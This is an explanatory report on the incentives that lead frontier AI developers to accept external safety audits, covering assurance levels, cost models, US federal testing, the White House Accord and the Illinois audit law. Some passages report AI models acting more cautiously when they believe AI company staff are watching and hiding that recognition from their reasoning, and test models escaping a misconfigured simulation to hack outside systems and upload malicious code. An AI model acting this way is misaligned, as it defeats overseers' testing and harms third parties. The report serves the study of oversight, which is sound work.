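# Incentives that lead private AI developers to consent to external safety review

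## What external review involves and why a developer might agree to it

An external safety review is an examination of an AI developer's models or safety practices by people outside the company who see information that the public does not. Reviewers may test a model before its release, read internal risk assessments, interview staff, or check whether the company keeps its published promises. These reviews mainly involve frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models that are among the most capable of their time.

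The law requires outside review in some industries. A US drug maker, for example, needs government approval before it can sell a new medicine. Frontier AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to allow external review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that participation was voluntary, that a few developers accounted for most of it, and that reviews usually took place under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Developers could influence when a review took place, what it covered and how much of it the public saw. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, six US companies have since agreed, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary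 and set no deadline for completing the audits. Whether review becomes regular therefore depends on companies' reasons for agreeing to it, and for continuing to agree once reviewers start to find problems.

### Evaluations, audits and compliance reviews

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Private evaluators do similar work. METR, a research organisation, measures how well models can carry out AI research on their own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals that the model's users did not set. Evaluators need at least black-box access, which lets them send the model prompts and read its answers. To learn the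 worst a model could do if its safeguards failed, they also need a version without the safeguards.

Good access does not guarantee a sound result. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they believe they are talking to, and answer AI company employees somewhat more cautiously. The average effect was small, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, which makes the effect harder for evaluators to spot.

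An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models was among the first audits of a frontier developer, according to Brundage and colleagues. The review was limited because METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive underlying evidence (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). A fuller audit needs internal documents, records of decisions and, above all, conversations with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none if nobody is available to explain them.

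A compliance review is narrower. It checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, which is the developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both committed to commissioning such reviews. The paper distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework would contain the risks if everyone followed it. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass a compliance review easily.

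Who should carry out a compliance review is less obvious than it looks. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm and rate the four largest accounting firms highly for handling secrets and running formal reviews, but poorly for knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR know the models and have never done this sort of review. The natural answer is to pair them, at the price of a more complicated contract and some blurring of responsibility. The reviewers can then draw on four layers of information:

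- organisation charts and board minutes, which show how the company means to govern itself;
- internal reports and process documents, which show how it turns those intentions into procedures;
- staff interviews and observation of daily work;
- test results, system logs and the models themselves.

Each further layer gives the reviewers firmer ground and exposes more of the company's secrets.

The industry may also create its own reviewer. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices US securities brokers.

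The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes three purposes of external review. Confirmation means re-running or scrutinising the company's own tests, which requires a near-identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules. In robustness work, assessors use their own methods, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards, and usually need longer hands-on access. Supplementation gives the company expertise it lacks, for example in biosecurity. This may make a model much safer without giving anyone else a reason to trust the developer.

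### How much a review can establish

Two reviews with the same name can differ greatly in what they prove. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a review's conclusion, whether or not it favors the company.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
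| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system; a few internal documents; written statements by the company | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; decision records and past incidents; interviews across teams | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
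| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant safety communications | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment, or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the computing hardware; unannounced inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

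The important difference between the levels is whether auditors set out to catch a company that lies, which they do only at AAL-3 and AAL-4. At AAL-1 they take the company's statements largely at face value, and at AAL-2 they verify a sample but assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They intend AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

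Their rough cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an engagement at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. These sums are small for companies that raise and spend billions, so fees are not the main reason thorough audits are still uncommon.

### The developer's decision

A simple rule helps to locate the real obstacles. A developer consents to a review when

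**gains from review + cost of refusing > fees and staff time + delay + leak risk + expected cost of an adverse finding**

*Gains* are the benefits a company gets from the review itself. Homewood and colleagues expect employees to follow the safety framework more closely when they know a check is coming, and expect the review to give assurance to both outsiders and the company's board. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about lapses that they never reported to their managers. Brundage and colleagues add commercial benefits: the company catches faults before they cause expensive incidents, wins over hesitant business and government customers, and has evidence of reasonable care to show a court. The best direct evidence for these gains is that government testers have found faults that developers then fixed before release. The case for the commercial gains relies mostly on the experience of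 other industries.

The *penalty for refusing* external review is what others withhold from a company that declines, such as a contract, an insurance policy, an investment or the benefit of the doubt. This penalty can be close to zero when participation is voluntary and negotiations are confidential, because outsiders may never learn that anyone asked for a review.

External review requires a developer to pay the reviewer and commit staff time. Senior managers negotiate the terms, engineers sit for interviews, and lawyers check what information leaves the company. Part of this burden is the same however narrow the review, so it is heavier for small companies.

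*Delay* is the number of days the review postpones a release, multiplied by the daily loss in sales and competitive position. A three-month review that ends before the model is ready causes no delay.

*Leak risk* is the chance that secrets escape through the reviewer, multiplied by the damage. The most serious case is theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because a thief could then run the model without its safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties of all kinds at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They think reviewers are unlikely to exploit their access, and that reviews may improve security on balance by exposing weak points. Reading rooms, escorts and records of every file a reviewer opens reduce the risk further. Technical methods that let outsiders test a model without being able to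 copy it are less mature. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used only small systems that were not in commercial service.

The *expected cost of an adverse finding* is the probability that the reviewer concludes that a model or practice is unsafe or breaks a commitment, multiplied by the harm that conclusion would do to the company. This harm can include bad publicity, a release delayed for repairs, and lawsuits. A review that shows a company knew of a danger and did nothing may help a plaintiff prove negligence, which is one reason for proposals to give reviewed firms legal protection. A company can also suffer this harm when the reviewer is mistaken.

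Suppose a reviewer charges $2 million and the company's staff spend $3 million worth of time on the review. The review also delays the release by 14 days, at $5 million a day, and there is a 10% chance of a finding that would cost $300 million. These figures are invented, and the example assumes no risk of leaks to keep the calculation short.

| Cost (invented figures) | Review holds up the release | Review runs alongside development |
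|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's fees | $2m | $2m |
| Staff time | $3m | $3m |
| Delay | $70m | $0 |
| Expected cost of an adverse finding | $30m | $30m |
| **Total** | **$105m** | **$35m** |

Fees and staff time make up about 5% of the $105 million, as much as a single day of delay costs. A government or foundation that paid the reviewer's entire bill would lower the total by less than 2%, whereas finishing the review a week sooner would lower it by a third. Incentives for a company in this position should therefore prioritize shortening the review over paying for it.

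The proportions depend on the inputs. Fees and staff time would be a much heavier burden for a small developer whose releases earn little per day, and a subsidy might decide whether it agrees to review. The cost of a day's delay also varies. Part of it comes from falling behind competitors, and that part shrinks if they have to wait as well. A requirement that binds the whole industry can therefore cost each developer less than the same review would cost one that volunteered alone. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that selective participation puts the more responsible developers at a disadvantage.

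If the review runs alongside development and postpones nothing, the total cost falls to $35 million. A government contract worth $50 million in profit, open only to reviewed companies, would then be enough to win consent, though it would not be in the first case. The possible finding now accounts for 86% of the cost, so the useful incentives are those that change how a finding affects the company. Some of these are honest. Brundage and colleagues, for example, would let companies correct factual errors and repair faults before the auditor publishes. A company can also lower the cost by finding a more lenient reviewer.

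How much review can move off the critical path depends on what is being audited. Gomez and colleagues wrote about internal audit, which a company's own board commissions, but their estimates of friction carry over reasonably well because external review involves the same people and systems. Audits of governance, meaning who may approve or stop a release, hardly interfere with deployment. Audits of security and monitoring interfere somewhat, and audits of the model itself directly hold up release. Gomez and colleagues also cite an average of roughly 110 days between major releases, so an AAL-2 audit that started afresh with every finished model and delayed its release until the audit ended could take up most of the time before the next release.

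Much of the preparation for external review can happen before the model is final. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders help most when they examine the design of a company's tests while the company can still change them. Replication, however, needs a model very close to the final one. A short wait at the end is probably unavoidable for some tests, but companies can avoid a wait of months.

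### Why an easy review is more attractive than a searching one

The same rule explains why a company might welcome reviewers and then keep them away from anything important. Homewood and colleagues describe a "minimalist" compliance review and a "comprehensive" one. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm reads high-level documents, the company picks the date and announces that a review took place, and no release waits for the result. In the comprehensive version, the accountants bring in technical specialists, examine internal communications and the models, and test a detailed list of controls every year. The company publishes a summary and holds back certain releases until it has fixed key failings. Every cost in the rule is higher for the comprehensive version, but the gain is higher only if outsiders can tell the two versions apart.

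In another invented example, customers give any reviewed company $20 million of extra business. An easy review costs $1 million in fees and staff time and has a 1% chance of producing the $300 million finding, for an expected cost of $4 million. A thorough review costs $10 million and has a 40% chance of the same finding, for an expected cost of $130 million. Neither causes delay. With these figures, the company accepts the easy review and refuses the thorough one, even if its managers are sincere about safety in general.

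A searching review can also benefit the developer, because it finds real faults. If fixing those faults prevents an expected $200 million of harm, a company that would bear the whole loss should agree to any review that costs it less than that. If three quarters of the loss would fall on other people, the company saves only $50 million and should refuse a review that costs it more. A developer's consent to hard scrutiny thus depends heavily on how much of the damage from an accident it would bear.

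Practice fits this account fairly well. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in late 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have, and few had seen anything of a model's inner workings. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Such limits also have innocent explanations, since weights are worth stealing and qualified assessors are scarce. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company fears leaks or fears what assessors might find, because it will ask for the same restrictions in either case.

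Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has offered something closer to a searching review. In September 2026 he proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, and said that at Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Amodei also called for slower AI progress, and the outside evaluators were meant to make the slowdown verifiable. A company may therefore value review for what it proves about its rivals, a benefit separate from sales. The critics Krywko interviewed were unimpressed. Chiodo objected to the company keeping any right to redact, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, thought that evaluators who work beside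 the staff would come to share their outlook.

A reviewer that relies on a large client also has reason to go easy on it, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result, because the client can hire someone else next year. Reviewers have a financial interest in a good reputation too, which limits this leniency. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless want standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. For AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

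### Four tests of routine review

An incentive achieves little if it produces only easy reviews, or one thorough review that is never repeated. Four tests distinguish routine review from occasional consent, and they apply equally whether the incentive is a law, a purchasing rule or an insurer's demand.

Reviews may take place at set times, after set events, or when the company chooses. A company that chooses its own dates can wait until its record looks good. Annual review is the norm in many industries, but it suits things that change slowly, such as governance, better than it suits models. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the interval to the pace of change. They would examine the organisation every year or half-year, review again at each major release or after a serious incident, and monitor the deployed system's behaviour automatically.

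A review passes the test of scope if someone other than the developer has a say in what the reviewers examine. Frontier companies run many models at once, including internal versions with fewer restrictions, so an accurate report on the best-behaved product can mislead readers about the rest. Reviewers also need the freedom to pursue unexpected problems. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers currently engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". By that description, the developer decides, so the practice fails both this test and the test of schedule.

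The test for **publication** is whether the public sees a result. Complete disclosure would give thieves and attackers useful information, so the realistic standard is a summary that states the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusion, and that the auditor confirms is fair. This is the most debatable of the four tests. The World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps the results of its plant reviews confidential, and Homewood and colleagues accept that confidentiality can make employees more candid. But confidential results are useful to an industry whose members can put pressure on one another, and they give customers, investors and voters nothing to act on.

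A developer's incentive to agree to external review depends partly on whether it would lose something definite by refusing, or by admitting reviewers and then withholding what they need. In financial auditing, an auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors similarly draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without good reason. This remedy works only after a company has let the auditor in. If a company refuses review altogether, the penalty has to come from someone who can withhold something the company wants.

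## Government pressure: testing agreements, the White House accord and audit laws

A government has more leverage over AI developers than a customer or an investor does, because it can keep a model off the market. No US statute requires a federal licence to release a model, so officials in Washington have relied on agreements, requests and, in one case, an export-control order. Illinois went further in July 2026 and required annual audits by law. Developers accepted some of these measures and fought others, and the differences between them help to explain why developers consent to external review.

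### Testing agreements

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading developers to promise to test their systems before release, and it set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. Those promises led to the first testing agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024. When the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, observers expected it to drop safety work in favour of speeding up AI development. It kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Commerce Department also renegotiated the two older agreements. CAISI can now evaluate all five companies' models before and after public release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by early June, according to The Standing's *White House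 orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

These tests give developers benefits that private reviewers cannot easily supply. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), cites federal testers' expertise and access to classified systems. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office describes the centre's staff as a resource that the leading companies trust.

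Government pressure may also have helped bring about the May agreements. The Commerce Department announced them one day after news reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release. The agreements took longer than a day to negotiate, so the reports did not cause them, but the companies may well have already known what officials were considering.

A developer that consents to testing by one government does not necessarily consent to testing by another. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Testing is voluntary in both countries, but by then Anthropic had learned that the US government was prepared to delay a release.

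### What happens when the government objects

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order meant to establish a procedure for federal testing. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. After that, the model goes first to "trusted partners" that the company and the government choose together.

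Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, stress that participation is voluntary and that the order rules out any licensing or clearance requirement, but they warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Taking part could also be expensive when a model is otherwise ready, because the thirty-day wait is more than a quarter of the average gap between major releases that Gomez and colleagues cite.

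OpenAI published its own blueprint on the day of the order. OpenAI wanted CAISI, a civilian body, to do this work instead of the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Developers have a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, since they cannot show customers the results of classified tests.

Even before the procedure, officials had objected to Anthropic's plans for Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company released it in April only to a small group of firms, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, the White House opposed the plan, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026). Officials were reasonably concerned about security, because unauthorised users had gained access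 to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. They were also concerned about computing capacity. The NSA was itself using Mythos, and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* suggests that officials did not want new customers to compete with it.

The government's next objection came as an order on 12 June, which told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Even some of its own employees lost access. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic protested that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's safeguards, and that applying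 the same standard to everyone would in effect stop all new releases. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted US companies and institutions, according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026).

In late June two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked but did not require OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and a source told CNN that the company saw the limited release as a path to a public one, Hiru News reports. The White House cleared the launch in July after technical testing and talks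 with OpenAI executives, according to DW.

In practice, an objection leads to a restricted release, a period of testing and negotiation, and eventually permission. OpenAI had just watched Anthropic switch off its best models, so it had little reason to find out what would happen if it refused. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* describes the summer as an interim period in which working with the government on a launch did not seem very voluntary. Even a short shutdown can cost far more than the fees and staff time for most reviews, so a company that expects one will agree to almost any test that avoids it.

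Developers consented quickly under this pressure, but review did not become routine. The government had not published a standard for models to meet, so developers could not prepare for the test or predict how long it would take. Lehane complained in July that "an undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent safety regime and asked for consistent, repeatable testing. Political support was also uncertain, which gave developers a reason to stall if they expected opponents such as David Sacks to win. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly warned that restricting the best American models put the country's AI strategy at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

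### Who the government's testers answer to

CAISI lost much of its independence during the same months. The Standing reports that in June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. Companies would still submit models, but the results would mostly stay secret. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

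The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The Associated Press then found that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its article, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), relies on two anonymous former government officials. The centre's director lost the job in April, within days of starting. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since.

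Cairncross and Kratsios run the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If the centre's officials report to them, the same people will supervise the tests and influence the release. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings to please the industry. A company in a legal fight with the administration, as Anthropic was over military use of its models, might instead doubt that it would get a fair test. Published reports would best answer these fears because outsiders could check the reasoning, but the centre no longer publishes any.

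The centre's budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, limits what it can do. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, the whole budget would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits a year, with nothing left for research or for testing Chinese models.

Some people see an advantage in the new arrangement because closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. Companies also take a tester more seriously when its superiors can stop a launch, so they may consent more readily. But the arrangement does little for anyone who wants to rely on the results, because a finding from an office that also negotiates releases may reflect the negotiation.

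### The White House Accord

The administration's next step addressed a different problem, models that broke into other people's computer systems. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents, and Google confirmed one, which The Indian Express covered in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

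The developers' own testing caused these break-ins, but the affected systems belonged to outsiders, so the developers had less reason of their own to pay for careful review.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

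1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
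4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that repairs happen.

The fourth layer matters to an outside reviewer because it lets the auditor bypass managers who would prefer not to hear bad news. The third is weaker than it looks because the company designs the controls that the auditor assesses. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

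Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Microsoft had accepted government testing in May. The Accord creates no legal duties, though its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them.

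A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force took charge of the follow-up. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate fixes. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

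The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan sets out from the White House's statement:

| Date | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
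| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

The order of these dates is odd. The companies will hire auditors a month before the due date for the minimum standards those auditors might check. The board committee may meet to review compliance on the day the standards take effect, when it would have almost nothing to review.

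*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) identifies three gaps in the White House accord. The White House wants controls on models in "critical areas" but has not defined them. The December 31 deadline is for hiring the auditor, with no date set for finishing an audit. A company that misses a deadline faces no clear penalty. The accord is even less firm on board meetings, which the companies "will aim" to hold by the end of January, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

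A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a small audit of its own choosing. Even that has some value, because a company that has appointed an auditor has to explain itself if no audit follows, and the task force will notice which of the six companies have appointed nobody. But the Associated Press found in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, and the task force now communicates with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body.

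### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has filled most of these gaps for the companies its law covers. Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, making it the first US law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

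The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also show competence, including experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

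The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. It may protect its secrets by restricting note-taking and copying, or by making the auditor read documents on its premises. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, does not expressly give auditors the right to interview staff, even though they depend heavily on people who can explain the documents. An auditor could argue that it needs interviews to complete the assessment of internal controls that the report must include.

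The report must also state whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describe any material failures and explain what evidence the auditor saw. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Redactions need a justification. The explanation of methods lets readers distinguish a thorough audit from a quick reading of policy documents.

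A company that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and EU fines can be much larger. The maximum fine still exceeds the estimated fee for an audit at the lowest assurance level, so on fees alone a company saves money by complying. But the fine is too small to sway a company that expects a damaging finding. In that case, the law depends on large companies' reluctance to break it openly, which is probably strong because everyone would notice the missing report and the attorney general would have an easy case.

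| Test of routine review | Federal testing before release | White House Accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Up to 30 days before a release, if the developer agrees | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing or repeating an audit | Every year from 2028 |
| Scope | Government agencies choose the tests, mainly of hacking ability | Whether the company's own controls work, in areas still undefined | Compliance with the law and with the company's own safety framework |
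| Publication | The centre has stopped publishing | None required | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| Cost of refusing | No formal penalty, but officials may hold up a release | None stated | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

The Illinois law's weak point is its scope, because the audit checks whether a company keeps promises that the company wrote itself. The company can also be fined for breaking them, which gives it a reason to promise less. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that several safety frameworks already contain commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" ask outside experts for comments. The law requires each framework to cover subjects such as risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but a company can still set its thresholds high.

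### Why earlier audit duties disappeared, and why this one survived

Two other states considered the same requirement and dropped it. California's legislators removed an audit duty from SB 53 before passing the bill in 2025. New York's legislature passed one in the RAISE Act, but it was removed during months of negotiation that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern centre. Under both final laws, developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors, a commitment that each company defines for itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

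The industry made similar arguments in Illinois. According to Capitol News Illinois in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, TechNet, a technology trade association, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. NetChoice, another trade association, argues in *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026) that neither the companies nor auditors could meet the requirement in time. The head of the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, objected that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors. A coalition of AI start-ups complained of the cost, although the revenue threshold exempts almost all of them for now.

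The complaint about standards is partly right, because the law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and frontier AI has few of either. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified firms at first, because financial auditors lack knowledge of AI safety and AI researchers often lack experience of formal audits. But the law gives everyone almost 18 months to prepare, and the NYU Stern centre argues that a fixed date will create a market for auditors. Investment in training them would be hard to justify without a fixed date. The audit also avoids the most subjective question, whether a model is safe enough.

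Amendments answered some of the objections. An early version was so loose that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said his next-door neighbour could have been an auditor. Legislators then specified who may carry out an audit and what it must include, added protection for company secrets and moved the start from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic was among those that asked for changes. A supporter of the bill told WIRED that companies could hire one of the four largest accounting firms or a research group such as METR (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

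Illinois also differed from New York because two of the companies subject to the duty wanted it. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said the law would establish "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". OpenAI mainly argued for uniformity. Lehane wants states to pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, which would give companies one set of rules to follow instead of fifty. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", and Lehane lists independent audits among the three elements the state laws should share.

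The Illinois law allows the state to accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if the federal government adopts rules with equivalent audits and incident reporting. The Accord is unlikely to qualify in its present form, because it is a pledge and its audits have no schedule or published results.

### Forestalling stricter law or binding rivals

These events allow a rough test of two explanations. Companies may volunteer for review to persuade legislators that a stricter law is unnecessary, in which case they would support voluntary pledges and resist binding duties. Or they may be willing to accept review only once their rivals have to accept it too, in which case they would support a binding duty as long as it covers the whole industry.

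The Accord fits the first explanation well. By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which the publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause third parties. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

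None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI draft has only one Republican backer. The president also opposes robust regulation. But even a small chance of regulation is enough to justify an inexpensive pledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that mandatory approval would cost a developer $1 billion and that signing the Accord makes such a law less likely by a tenth of a percentage point. Signing is then worth $1 million, which more than covers an audit at the lowest level. A company might therefore accept a small audit long before it expects Congress to act. Others might stay out because, if the pledge does ward off regulation, non-signers such as Microsoft and Amazon benefit as much as the six companies that signed.

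The first explanation fits Illinois less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI supported a binding law there that most of the industry's trade groups opposed. Fernandez's remark about every leading developer and Lehane's wish for a common baseline both come close to stating the second explanation. Both statements deserve some suspicion, since companies almost always describe their lobbying as public-spirited.

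The second explanation is also incomplete. The Illinois law applies equally to Google and Meta, but Anthropic and OpenAI were the only large developers to endorse it, and a trade group whose partners include Google asked legislators to reject it. One possible reason is that complying requires less new work from some companies than others. Anthropic and OpenAI had let government testers examine their models since 2024, and Anthropic had already committed to reviews of its compliance with its own framework. A company that already does much of the required work loses little from the law and gains if rivals have to spend more to catch up.

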